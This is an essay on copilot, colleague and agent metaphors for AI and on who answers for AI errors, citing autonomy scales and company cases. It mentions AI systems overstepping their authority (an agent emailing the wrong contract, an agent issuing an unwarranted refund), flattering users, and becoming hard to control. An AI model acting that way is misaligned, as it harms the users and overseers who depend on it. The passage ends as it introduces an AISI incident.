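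As a machine takes over more of the work, the person's job turns into watching it, and people are bad at watching. In a classic study, even highly motivated people who were looking out for rare events struggled to stay attentive for more than about half an hour.

Taking back control is also hard for someone who hasn't been following events. In 1985 an engine failed on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747. The crew's reliance on the autopilot helped disorient the pilot, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet.

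Pilots who rarely fly by hand or diagnose faults get worse at both. They need both skills when the automation fails, so airlines regularly give them faults to handle in simulators. Investigators of early autopilot accidents also found that some pilots had shown what researchers call automation bias, accepting whatever the system indicated or doing nothing until it alerted them.

Sellen and Horvitz conclude that designers should keep people involved throughout a task, and should ask whether the software could monitor the person's work, as a spellchecker does, instead of the person monitoring the software. Users should be able to choose how closely they supervise, with light supervision for familiar tasks where little is at stake. Systems should show a confidence level for each answer. New users should see examples of wrong output early, and companies should search their usage data for signs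 that people accept everything the system produces.

This is good advice, but nearly all of the evidence for it concerns autopilots. That makes it more relevant to AI, which is also a machine, but less relevant to the word "copilot". The only accident cited that involves junior crew is the Tenerife disaster of 1977, the deadliest in aviation history. One contributing factor was that junior crew on the KLM aircraft were reluctant to challenge their captain, which is a different danger from humans trusting an autopilot too much.

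### The software and the second pilot

Merriam-Webster defines a copilot as "a qualified pilot who assists or relieves the pilot but is not in command". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich quotes this definition in *From copilot to co-existence* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public. The parts of the definition fit AI to different degrees.

An airline captain can presume that a copilot is competent, even if they met that morning, because the copilot holds a licence, has trained on that type of aircraft, and goes back for regular checks. Nobody licenses software to process invoices. Developers publish test scores and customers can run trials, but a good average score is weak evidence of how the software will handle one firm's untidy payment records. Users have to rely on the seller or find out whether the system is competent by using it.

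AI systems have become more like copilots mainly in their ability to relieve the pilot. Two airline pilots commonly take turns flying, and the copilot can land the aircraft if the captain falls ill. In 2021, GitHub Copilot could only make suggestions, while current systems can carry out a whole workflow. But the pilot who isn't flying monitors the one who is, whereas an office worker who hands a workflow to an AI system and goes to a meeting may leave nobody monitoring it.

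Airlines now train copilots to challenge the captain, and captains to listen. Software can also raise objections, but only if its makers designed it to and gave it the information it needs. A system that tells users what they want to hear, like Mollick's flattering intern, is more like the silent crew at Tenerife.

A human copilot also answers for her own conduct. If she makes a serious error, she may lose her job or her licence, and accident investigators will examine what both pilots did. Software has nothing comparable to lose, as Bryson argued. The developer could accept the copilot's share of the responsibility, but calling the product a copilot doesn't commit the developer to that.

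The user's power to reject any suggestion is only part of a captain's final authority. A captain can also delay the departure, refuse an aircraft with a fault or divert to another airport. Many people who approve an AI system's work can reject individual items but can't slow the flow of items or switch the system off. Microsoft's promise of control can therefore hold for each suggestion but not for the whole job. These users must answer for the work as a captain answers for the flight, but they can't delay it and have no second pilot to share the responsibility.

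### A better airplane

Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, criticised the copilot metaphor almost 30 years before GitHub adopted the name. In 1992, researchers were excited about "interface agents", programs that would act like a butler or personal assistant. Weiser (1992), in *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, asked how a computer should help a pilot avoid a collision. An agent would act like a copilot and call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser instead wanted "a simpler, better airplane", with displays that kept the pilot aware of the surrounding traffic at all times, so that she would be no more likely to hit another aircraft than to walk into a wall.

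He also questioned whether computer users should want to be in command, since people at the top of hierarchies, such as presidents, have little control over their bureaucracies. In a later essay, *The World is not a Desktop*, he distrusted the appeal of a computer like a human being, "only more obedient", and observed that even a team of two people takes a lot of time and attention to run smoothly.

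The programmer Geoffrey Litt (2025), in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, revived the argument and applied it to current AI. A HUD, or head-up display, shows the horizon, altitude and other flight information on a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. Litt's everyday example is the spellchecker, which underlines a mistake without starting a conversation. Instead of asking AI to fix a bug, he sometimes has it build a display of how his program runs, which also helps him notice other problems.

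Better instruments would also make it fairer to blame the user. A pilot who turns right because a voice told her to has no time to examine the judgement she is relying on. If good instruments showed her the other aircraft, she would make the judgement herself, and any mistake would be much more clearly hers.

Weiser conceded that a good butler is invisible too, and that an agent may be better at jobs such as filtering information. Litt grants that copilots may suit routine, predictable work, much as pilots leave straight and level flight to the autopilot. He thinks instruments matter most in an emergency, such as landing on the Hudson River after a bird strike. This division is sensible when people can tell which situation they are in, but in office work they often can't, because an exceptional case may look exactly like the routine ones around it. Instruments also help only if people have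 time to look at them.

### When the captain stops deciding

In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, worry less about emergencies than about people accepting ordinary work that is just good enough. They expect developers to control factual errors, but many tasks have no single right answer, and people tend to settle for the first acceptable one. A summary can be accurate and still leave out what its readers most need to know. Users who approve such a summary without asking what is missing have put the work on autopilot and are in command only in name.

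Sarkar and colleagues differ little, if at all, from Sellen and Horvitz on this point, although Nerlich presents it as a disagreement. Both papers warn against the same slide, and Sarkar and colleagues cite Sellen and Horvitz's account of what went wrong with autopilots. They mainly add a remedy, which is to make the AI a "provocateur" as well as an assistant.

Their prototype helps people choose a shortlist from a spreadsheet, for example of job applicants. The user uploads the data and describes the goal. The system proposes up to five criteria, ranks the rows by them, and shows a short "provocation" beside each criterion about its weaknesses or alternatives. The user can rewrite the criterion, change its weight or delete it. In effect, the designers have given the software a copilot's duty to challenge the captain, although the provocations are mostly about the software's own suggestions.

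Sarkar and colleagues had not yet tested the prototype with users, but they cite an experiment by Danry and others in which people judged the logic of arguments better when an AI system asked them questions than when it gave them its assessment. Users may still learn to ignore the provocations, as many people ignore the standard warning that AI can make mistakes.

### Two messages in one word

Nerlich herself objects to how companies use the word "copilot", which can mean someone who assists and doesn't command or, more loosely, a partner or companion. She describes their use of it as "the same ambiguity, monetised in two directions at once". She argues that it lets companies suggest to investors that the AI is autonomous, does real intellectual work and is worth its price, while suggesting to users and regulators that it is subordinate and humans remain in control.

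The reassurance to users is easy to find in Microsoft's announcements. Nerlich gives an argument for the claim about the message to investors, but cites no investor documents. Comparing what companies tell shareholders and customers about the same product would be a fair test of that claim. The two messages are compatible up to a point, because a human copilot is both highly skilled and subordinate.

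They conflict when a company promises savings that depend on the customer not checking very much. Microsoft came close to this in 2023, when it offered a single audience hours saved on writing, sourcing and editing, and also mentioned prompting people to review and fact-check what Copilot produced. Careful fact-checking uses up some of those hours. A customer who keeps all the savings has probably given up some of the control, and can't easily complain, because the announcement put the customer in charge. This part of Nerlich's criticism seems right even if investors were never told anything different.

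### Who commanded the second payment

If the invoice system is an assistant, the clerk is the boss who signed the letter, and has to answer for the $40,000 after accepting the recommendation. In Mollick's terms, the firm had delegated invoice matching, expecting someone to review the results. But with 300 approvals a day, it had nearly automated the task without acknowledging it. Mollick also recommended delegation for unimportant work, and a payment of this size is important.

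To apply the copilot metaphor, we have to decide who the captain was. The finance manager configured the system. If he also set the number of approvals, he had more of a captain's powers than the clerk did, and much of the blame is his, as it is on the tool view. He could have foreseen the result too, since research on vigilance suggests that someone who watches for rare events all day will miss some. The clerk would deserve more of the blame if they had clicked past a clear warning on the screen.

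A human copilot who knew about the first payment and kept quiet would share the fault. Software can't be at fault, so that share falls to the developer if the system should have caught the duplicate. For a plain error like a duplicate, Sarkar and colleagues recommend "co-audit", automated help with finding and correcting mistakes, rather than a provocation. The equivalent of Weiser's better airplane here would be a screen that showed the first payment beside the second invoice, so that a clerk with a minute and a half could hardly miss the duplicate.

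## AI as a colleague: work and responsibility are shared

Colleagues can be equals, unlike a captain and a copilot, and a good colleague does her share of the work without close supervision. Calling AI a colleague, a teammate or a digital employee therefore implies more than calling it a copilot. It suggests that the AI has its own job and is responsible for doing it.

Here, "responsible" can also mean having a task to do. An accountant who is responsible for the payroll has the task of running it. If the payroll comes out wrong, she is also the first person her boss will ask for an explanation, and probably the first he will blame. People who have a task usually answer for it too, so offices can use one word for both. Software can take over a task without becoming answerable for it. Most arguments for the colleague metaphor are about how to divide tasks, while most arguments against it are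 about who answers when a task goes wrong.

### What teammates need from each other

The research behind the metaphor is older than today's AI. Researchers in human-autonomy teaming study people and partly self-directed machines that depend on each other to reach a common goal. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, found 76 papers that fitted this definition and reported data.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) discusses what such a team needs. It starts with four requirements for people to work together: they must agree to cooperate, be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning their shared knowledge and assumptions.

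Klein and colleagues call the agreement a Basic Compact. People rarely state it, but it obliges anyone about to drop out to warn the others. Drivers, for example, rely on each other to follow the rules of the road. A driver who has to break them to get someone to hospital may switch on her hazard lights to warn others not to rely on her.

Common ground takes more effort than it seems to. In an Army exercise that the researchers watched, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander and one of his staff could both see the display, but the commander couldn't tell whether the other man had noticed the event, so he called to make sure.

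Machines often fail to alert people to a problem in time. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the automation can compensate for the lost lift without alerting the crew. They may learn of the problem only when the automation reaches its limit, and then take over too late. A human colleague would probably have mentioned the ice. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues observe that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late. They also reject the advice that automation should be barely noticeable, because people need to think of the machine as taking part in the work. An earlier chapter, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), reduces the requirements to two: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

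If a person can see what her AI partner is doing, predict its next step and change its course, she has the knowledge and control that make it fair to blame her. So if designers followed this research closely, the human would be easier to hold responsible, which isn't what people usually expect from sharing work with a machine.

Predictability is a hard condition to meet, however. Klein and colleagues point out that making a machine more adaptable may also make it less predictable. Adjusting to each user's habits makes a system a better teammate, but it can also make the system's actions harder to anticipate.

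"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) held that no automation in existence or on the horizon could fully enter into a Basic Compact. It suggested that future machines might join a team as a young child or a novice does. Current AI systems are well past that in some respects, since they can discuss goals and explain a plan in ordinary language, but it is much less clear that they can make a commitment in the way a person does. A team can hardly share blame with an AI system until that question is answered, although the two may coordinate perfectly well in the meantime.

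### Search dogs and supertools

In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, later defended the word "teammate" in a modest sense. The committee says an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on "roles and responsibilities" and if it and the other members depend on each other's work. "Responsibilities" here means tasks, as when one crew member flies the plane and another navigates. The committee says that a teammate need not be human, humanlike or anyone's equal, and that people can keep control of it. It also considers giving AI systems humanlike features misleading.

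The committee prefers to compare AI with an animal. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a forum for specialists in how people work with machines, gives the usual example, a search-and-rescue team made up of people and dogs. The dog does a job its handler couldn't do, and the handler depends on it. But if the dog misses someone under the rubble, the handler or the rescue service has to explain the failure to an inquiry. A teammate in this sense can share the work without sharing the blame. This is far from the everyday meaning, since people who hear that they have a new colleague usually picture a person.

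Even when a team shares the work but not the responsibility, it can be hard to tell whose part went wrong. The National Academies describe an experiment in which two people and a piece of software jointly controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages in restricted English, but it didn't anticipate what its teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which caused delays. They also began to pick up the software's habits, until coordination broke down across the whole team. An investigator looking at a later mistake might have blamed a person for a habit that began with the software. The same research also found that software which modelled good coordination could subtly coach the people.

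The committee admits that nobody yet knows whether lessons from human teams, or from teams of people and animals, apply to teams that include AI. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks designers should stop looking for such lessons. He argues in *Human-Centered AI* that computers are "never liable or accountable", legally or morally, and that names should reflect this. He approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned", because the new name makes it clear that a pilot is responsible.

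Shneiderman also thinks the metaphor leads to worse machines. One team designed a rescue robot that sent text messages describing what its camera saw, as a human scout might, when a picture would have given the operators more information sooner. He wants designers to build what he calls supertools, such as telescopes and bulldozers, which are useful because they can do things people can't. His argument is much like Weiser's for a better airplane.

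The two sides' positions are fairly close. Shneiderman doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates, and the committee doesn't want designers to imitate people. They mainly disagree about whether designers who think in terms of teams will end up imitating people anyway, and one badly designed robot isn't enough evidence to settle that. Shneiderman's examples suit his argument unusually well. The da Vinci surgical robot, which he discusses at length, moves its instruments as the surgeon guides them, so the surgeon is clearly responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when a system plans and carries out the work by itself. Bruni and colleagues, who build systems for people and machines to use together, find the whole debate "quite sterile" and propose the word "sidekick", though a sidekick isn't usually held liable for damage either.

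### Software with an employee number

Businesses have a more practical reason to treat AI as a colleague. A new employee gets a job description, a manager and a place on the organisation chart, so other people know what she is supposed to do and whom to ask about her work. But a firm may install software without deciding any of these things.

By October 2025, the US bank BNY had more than 100 "digital employees" with logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Each can combine several AI programs. Picker and Shah (2026) report in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* that the number had reached 134 by the following February, and that some were doing jobs people had done the year before.

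Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm* gives the fullest description. BNY's first digital employee for payments reads the supplier's address on an international payment, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia, and checks the country code. It then passes the corrected payment to a person for review. The bank kept the task narrow to make the system easier to trust and audit. Checks that used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and the number of open payment investigations has fallen by nearly 80%. These figures need some caution because Microsoft is one of BNY's suppliers and the article gives no error rate. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, also sits on the board of OpenAI, as Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026) notes.

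Even so, this is a sensible way to run a payments system. Everyone knows what the software is for because its task is narrow. A named supervisor assigns its work and reviews the output, so someone is accountable from the start. Because the software has its own login, the bank can check its records to see which entries came from the software and which from people.

A bank could give any program an owner, a login and a short list of duties without calling it an "employee". But the word may help, because managers know what a new employee needs and might not think to ask who supervises a piece of software.

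The employee comparison can also obscure who needs correcting. BNY found that reviewers were sending back some of the system's responses out of habit, even though nothing was wrong with the responses. The team dealt with this as it would with a new hire, through "coaching, recalibration, retraining". The article doesn't make clear whether the software or the reviewers needed the coaching. If it was the reviewers, the bank was teaching the people who check the system to reject less of its work, which is safe only if the responses are right.

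Vendors use the metaphor too. In 2024 the columnist Gene Marks described Devin, which its maker presents as a software engineer, and Piper, a sales representative who "crushes her pipeline targets". Salinger (2026) reports in *Mariner's massive AI bet splits the firm into 'experience' and 'execution'* that a company called Humanity Labs was selling an AI "workforce" to wealth management firms. Vendors have a reason to use these words, since a customer who thinks of the product as a worker may compare its price with a salary rather than with the price of other software.

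Managers also hope that staff will accept AI more readily if it is presented as a colleague, but the evidence for this is weak. The consultancy Gartner agrees that humanlike qualities help adoption, and in its 2024 survey 71% of workers regarded interactive AI as a teammate. But Gartner's *Forget About AI Colleagues. Meet the AI Toolmates* also warns that calling AI "digital labor" can frighten people. It recommends using names that describe a task, such as "workflow assistant", and leaving AI out of headcount figures, though it also advises managers to treat choosing an AI system as a hiring decision. In an experiment led by Matthew Kropp of BCG, presenting an AI system as an employee did not make people keener to adopt AI.

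BNY uses more than one metaphor. When Vince told reporters that the bank doesn't think about AI in terms of headcount, he called it a "superpower" for staff, which is close to the exoskeleton metaphor. It would have been awkward to say the same about employees.

### Three days in July

Lattice, which sells software to human resources departments, tried to turn the metaphor into a product. On 9 July 2024 its chief executive, Franklin, announced that it would give "digital workers" official employee records. Lattice would also add them to organisation charts and take them through the same steps as human recruits, including "onboarding, goal setting, receiving feedback", according to HR Tech Feed's *Lattice Introduces Digital Worker Employee Records*. In *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment of AI*, Franklin (2024) argued that the AI workforce had already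 arrived, and that somebody needed to discover the problems and work out practical solutions. The same post now also records the company's retreat from the plan.

Hundreds of critical comments followed on social media. SHRM's *Lattice Scraps Plans to Treat AI Bots as Employees After Backlash* quotes one commenter who wrote that the plan "disrespects the humanity of your real employees". On 12 July the company said it would "not further pursue digital workers in the product". In the same statement, which Fortune (2024) also received, Franklin said the idea had raised questions that did not yet have clear answers. Lattice withdrew the digital workers but continued its other work on AI. A month later Franklin called the affair a "big misunderstanding" in HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains 'big misunderstanding' over AI rollout* (2024).

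The episode is better evidence that the metaphor can offend people than that it doesn't work. The critics objected to treating software as equal to staff, and three days was far too short a time to find out whether the records would have made anyone more accountable. BNY has since done much the same thing with its own systems, and has kept adding to them.

The announcement did confuse measuring performance with accountability. Personnel Today reported that Lattice's AI workers would have managers and be "held accountable to specific goals and standards", so that employers could assess them like anyone else. But an office can also set targets for a photocopier, and that doesn't make the photocopier answerable for missing them. The AI worker's manager would have had to explain its poor results, so the manager's name was the most useful part of its record.

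### What an AI colleague lacks

"It can't be hired or fired," Kropp said of AI, as quoted by Rogelberg (2026) in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. He added that there are no performance reviews for AI. BNY does review its AI, but the two don't really disagree, because reviewing software is different from reviewing a person.

BNY can correct, restrict or replace a digital employee, and the bank is planning a formal "offboarding" process for when a better version is available. Replacing the software removes a bad worker, as a dismissal does. But a dismissal also warns everyone else who has a career at stake, and, as Bryson argued, this warning doesn't work on software. If an AI system checks its work carefully, it does so because its developer built it that way.

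An AI system also cannot pay for the damage it does. Employees seldom cover the full cost of their mistakes either, but they can lose a bonus or a good reference. Software has no money or reputation of its own, so the entire loss falls on the firm, the developer, an insurer or the victim.

The metaphor also leaves no obvious place for the developer, because human colleagues don't have manufacturers. If a new accountant gets the payroll wrong, her employer doesn't complain to her university. Dismissing her ends her mistakes at that employer, but a faulty AI system may be making the same mistake for many other customers, each of which can see only its own results. A temporary worker from a staffing firm would be a closer comparison, because the firm chose the worker, knows about complaints from other clients and can send a replacement.

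People also owe their colleagues something. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced a ban on needless and sustained cruelty to its models, though whether they have moral status is highly uncertain, according to the news outlet Business Standard. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, objects that teaching models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control, the website TechSpot reported that December.

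### When "teammate" helped

People who build AI into products have to decide these things before anything goes wrong. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt, Flechais and Jirotka (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, for about an hour each, about their use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The interviewers avoided the words "tool" and "teammate" so that any such distinction would come from the participants. They later showed 15 of the participants a summary of the patterns found so far and asked how these compared with their own work.

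Participants were comfortable with AI as a teammate for brainstorming and early design, where ideas were provisional and a person would choose among them. A software engineer said the model was useful when it felt like brainstorming with another engineer, as long as everyone was clear that the final reasoning was the human's.

Teams became uneasy when a model contributed to the judgement itself. A user researcher said that in such cases "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". If the answer was wrong, colleagues could not easily tell whose error it was or justify the decision to the rest of the company. Some teams narrowed the model's task or added reviews until a person was visibly in control again. Others gave up on systems that worked well technically. One engineer said the breakthrough came from making the role clearer rather than making the model better.

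This result follows partly from the definitions, since Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a teammate as a system with "shared or ambiguous agency", which already implies some ambiguity about errors. The interviews record how people explained their decisions, so they can't show whether anyone actually took responsibility for errors. The brainstorming cases are more informative. In those cases, people talked about the model as a partner and had no trouble over responsibility, because they knew who would decide. This suggests that the trouble comes from unclear authority more than from calling the model a teammate or partner.

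BNY calls its payments system an employee, but the system has a narrow task and a person reviews its output, so by the standards of these interviews it is a tool. In an interview for *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame* (Smith, 2026), Kathy Gersch, who runs the change-management firm Kotter, also puts "coworker" and "tool" at two ends of a spectrum. She thinks firms need to explain clearly what each AI system is for, wherever it falls.

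### Whose share of the second payment

If the invoice system is a colleague in the everyday sense, it and the clerk each did a share of the work badly. If both were people, their manager might reprimand both, perhaps the clerk less severely, since the clerk was relying on a colleague's work. But nobody can usefully reprimand software, so someone has to decide who is responsible for its share. If nobody does, the clerk may take the blame for both shares, or may blame the software, leaving no one responsible for its share.

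A firm that followed BNY's example would have a written job description to consult. If checking for duplicates was the system's duty, its supervisor would have to explain the failure to the directors, and the developer might be at fault, as on the tool view. If it was the clerk's duty, the clerk's workload matters again. If it was nobody's duty, whoever divided up the work is mostly to blame. The firm still loses the $40,000 unless the supplier returns it or the developer's contract covers it.

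Klein and colleagues would probably ask how much common ground the clerk and the system had. A recommendation to pay could mean that the system had searched past payments and found nothing, or only that the invoice matched an order. A clerk who couldn't tell the difference had very little common ground with the system, and the people who designed the screen and the workflow are responsible for that. If the system had no access to past payments, they could have added a note saying so to the recommendation. The note would have to appear only on the invoices where it mattered, because a clerk who saw it 300 times a day would soon stop reading it.

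## AI as an agent: authority is delegated

An agent works in people's absence, unlike a colleague, who works alongside them. Someone who hires an agent to sell a house doesn't expect to attend every viewing. Companies now call AI systems agents when they carry out a task over many steps without supervision, and the word probably describes what these systems do better than the other five metaphors. It is also the most ambiguous of the six, because people use it for software, for representatives and for anyone who can fairly be blamed.

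### Three meanings of "agent"

In computer science, an agent is something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually to reach a goal. This definition is so broad that even a thermostat arguably qualifies. In business and law, an agent is a representative who acts for a principal. In moral philosophy, an agent is a being that can understand reasons for and against an action and can fairly be held responsible for it. An estate agent is both a representative and a moral agent, while a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent only in the computer science sense.

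Suppose a firm's AI agent emails one customer's contract to another. The account manager apologises and says that the agent chose the wrong attachment, that it was at fault because it had no authority to send contracts, and that the firm has switched it off. Her explanation uses "agent" in three senses. "Chose" is true of a software agent. "No authority" treats the software as a representative, who must stay within limits set by a principal. "At fault" is true only of a moral agent. Using one word for all three makes the explanation sound reasonable, but nobody has shown that the software can be at fault. She also doesn't mention whoever gave it access to the contracts and the email account.

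The commentator Rod Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, thinks explanations like hers are becoming a habit in meetings and vendor briefings, though he doesn't measure how common the habit is. He replies that a human always created the conditions for what the agent did.

The same confusion can lead to the opposite mistake. Margaryan argued that AI is not an agent because it lacks intention and self-reflection. That is a good reason to deny that AI is a moral agent, but it doesn't show that software can't choose how to do a task.

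Computer scientists disagree about how much independence the word "agent" implies. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of autonomy that runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent, where only a fully autonomous system counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, points out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, and that the word didn't historically require it. A buyer may therefore expect far more independence from an "agent" than the engineers who chose the name intended.

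### The case for the word

Programmers used to give software both a goal and a method. In Trent's example, someone who wanted a payroll file had to specify the query, the checks and the format. People give an AI agent a goal, such as "Resolve this ticket", and often let it choose the method. The metaphors "tool" and "exoskeleton" don't obviously account for that choice, but "agent" does, because representatives have always chosen how to do their jobs.

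In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), Christian List discusses how people attribute beliefs and goals to firms and states. If a company can be an agent without having a single mind of its own, calling software an agent needn't imply that it has a human mind.

Its greatest advantage is that people already have rules for delegating work. Suppose a gallery sends a buyer to an auction to bid for a particular painting, and tells her to spend no more than $20,000. The details vary between countries, but English and American law have rules about several things that could go wrong:

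- **Scope of authority.** The buyer may bid for that painting up to the limit. If she bids $30,000 and the auctioneer couldn't have known about the limit, the gallery usually has to pay, but it can claim its loss from her.
- **Loyalty.** She can't take a secret commission from the seller, or buy the painting for herself.
- **Monitoring.** She has to keep accounts and tell the gallery what it needs to know.
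- **Passing the job on.** She can't send her cousin to bid instead, unless the gallery agrees.
- **The principal's answerability.** The gallery has to honour what she does within her authority, even though nobody else from the gallery was in the room.

A manager who thinks of software as a representative has a reason to settle these points before switching it on. The points are easy to overlook if the manager thinks of the software as a tool, because a tool can't exceed its authority.

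*When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* (2026), an article by the Johannesburg company Treescape Technologies, describes what happens when a firm leaves an AI agent's scope vague. The agent refunds a customer within seconds, and finance later finds that the purchase was too old to qualify and that the customer never returned the item. The agent's objective might have been to "resolve customer complaints quickly", which could mean explaining the policy, sending a replacement or giving a refund. The company recommends naming a business owner who understands the process and has the authority to approve the agent's purpose, limits and acceptable risks, which is close to what a careful principal does with a new representative.

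### When there is nobody to sue

Now suppose the gallery uses a program to bid in an online auction. The gallery can set its account to block any bid above $20,000, which is more reliable than telling a person to stay under that limit. But if the limit is only an instruction and the program exceeds it, the gallery has to pay. It could recover the difference from a human agent who disobeyed, but not from a program.

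Loyalty also changes, because a program has no use for a secret commission, though its developer might. If the developer earned fees from certain auction houses, the program could favour them without the gallery finding out. A duty of loyalty would make sense here only if the developer owed it. Economists also address disloyalty by paying agents so that their interests match the principal's, for example with a bonus for buying cheaply. A bonus can't motivate a program, so the gallery has to rely on how the developer trained it and how clearly the gallery described what it wanted.

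The gallery can monitor a program more closely than it can monitor a buyer, because software can record everything it does. Deterrence doesn't work on software, as Bryson argued, so the gallery has to rely on monitoring and technical limits instead.

The rule about passing the job on matters more for AI than at auctions, because one AI system may draft a plan, another may look up the data and a third program may make the payment. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) mentions the term "responsibility cascade", from a framework in the journal *Digital Society*, for the way moral responsibility diminishes with each step. A principal can prevent some of this, but only by limiting which programs an agent can access, since it can't punish an agent that breaks the rule.

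The principal's own answerability carries over best from human agents to software. The victim of a human agent's mistake may be able to pursue both the agent and the principal, but when the agent is software, the principal is the obvious person left to pursue, unless the developer shares responsibility. The law professor Simon Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many of these mistakes but has more trouble when delegation turns into loss of control. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the largest gaps in the liability of developers.

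### From operator to observer

The amount of authority people delegate varies widely. Engineers have graded it at least since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines remotely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to that one and, for AI agents, adopts the five levels proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025). Each level is named after what is left for the user to do.

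| User's role | How the work proceeds | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action and the agent acts on command | The user controls each step |
| Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and carry out the work together | The user can follow progress, change the agent's work or take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The user can influence the work by answering |
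| Approver | The agent works alone unless it fails, meets a serious risk or needs permission | The user approves or refuses, and may decide in advance which actions need approval |
| Observer | The agent plans and does everything | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch |

Naming the levels after the user's role makes it easier to see what a person can fairly answer for. An operator who directs every step is responsible much as a carpenter using a tool is. A consultant can be blamed for bad advice, but hardly for a step the agent never asked about. An observer may see every action in the logs but have no way to change one except by stopping everything.

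The two scales use the name "consultant" differently. In the DeepMind scale, the consultant is the AI, which waits until someone asks for its help, while in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the person, who waits for the AI to ask. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator at the collaborator level, although the operator in their scale is a human, and they place Devin, the AI software engineer, at the approver level.

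The levels measure how much people leave to the system, which is different from how capable it is. People can let a very limited system work unsupervised or keep a very capable one under close control. One example at the observer level is Voyager, an AI agent that works alone, but only in the video game *Minecraft*. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That seems to contradict the Voyager example, but the survey uses a scale on which a fully autonomous system can perform every task without oversight.

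Somebody therefore has to choose the level, and often it isn't the user. A firm that gives an AI agent access to its bank account and tells one employee to monitor the logs has made that employee an observer. The scale shows how little the employee can do, but it leaves out the manager who chose the level.

Feng and colleagues also list open problems at each level. For approvers, they ask how to prevent disengagement and "meaningless approvals". For observers, they ask what should happen after someone presses the off switch. For example, stopping an agent halfway through a batch of payments could leave some suppliers unpaid and nobody sure which ones.

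### An expert panel on "autonomous decision makers"

A firm that delegates work to an AI agent may be tempted to treat the decisions as the agent's own. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG, the consultancy behind the exoskeleton experiment, presented a panel of AI experts with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail."

According to SmarterArticles, 29 experts responded, of whom 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed. That is 21 people in favour and five against. The group was small and invited, so its opinions can't establish which side is right.

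Chesterman was in the majority. He distinguished engineering autonomy from moral or legal autonomy, and warned that the more people speak of agents "deciding", the easier it becomes for firms and governments to escape responsibility. He described the result as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, called "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction" that permits "blame laundering with better vocabulary". In his view, people have to carry moral weight because machines can't.

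Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that treating agents as autonomous decision makers doesn't necessarily make responsible governance fail. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management rejected the approach for high-stakes decisions but said it "may be just fine" elsewhere.

The disagreement may be smaller than the votes suggest, because the statement is ambiguous. Treating an agent as an autonomous decision maker might mean letting it take the blame, which Chesterman and Shah object to. It might also mean expecting it to choose methods that nobody anticipated, and limiting in advance what it can do. Governance that didn't expect such choices would be worse, and someone could consistently reject the first approach and insist on the second.

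The article on the panel, by Elizabeth Renieris and three colleagues, recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision. It also recommends governing "the system, not the agent", so that responsibility is shared among the developers who built it, the firm that deploys it and the people who decided what it may do. SmarterArticles argues that these two recommendations are in tension, since it is much easier for a firm to write down a name than to divide responsibility across several organisations. A court or a newspaper will then look first at the named employee, who may have had little power over the system. That would put them in Elish's moral crumple zone.

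There is some evidence that this happens with decision-making software. SmarterArticles describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. Some worked with systems that made a decision themselves, such as whether to approve a loan, and left the worker to explain it. One said of the system's decisions, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The interviewees were chosen to be varied rather than representative, so the interviews can't show how common the arrangement is.

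The two recommendations are compatible if the named person can change the agent's permissions, refuse to deploy it and demand answers from the developer. Treescape's business owner would come close to having these powers, unlike a clerk at the end of the process.

### Describing the July 2026 incident

When an agent goes wrong, anyone describing what happened also has to decide what to attribute to the software and what to attribute to the people who set it to work. One such incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Both the institute and the model's developer described it at length, so their accounts can be compared.

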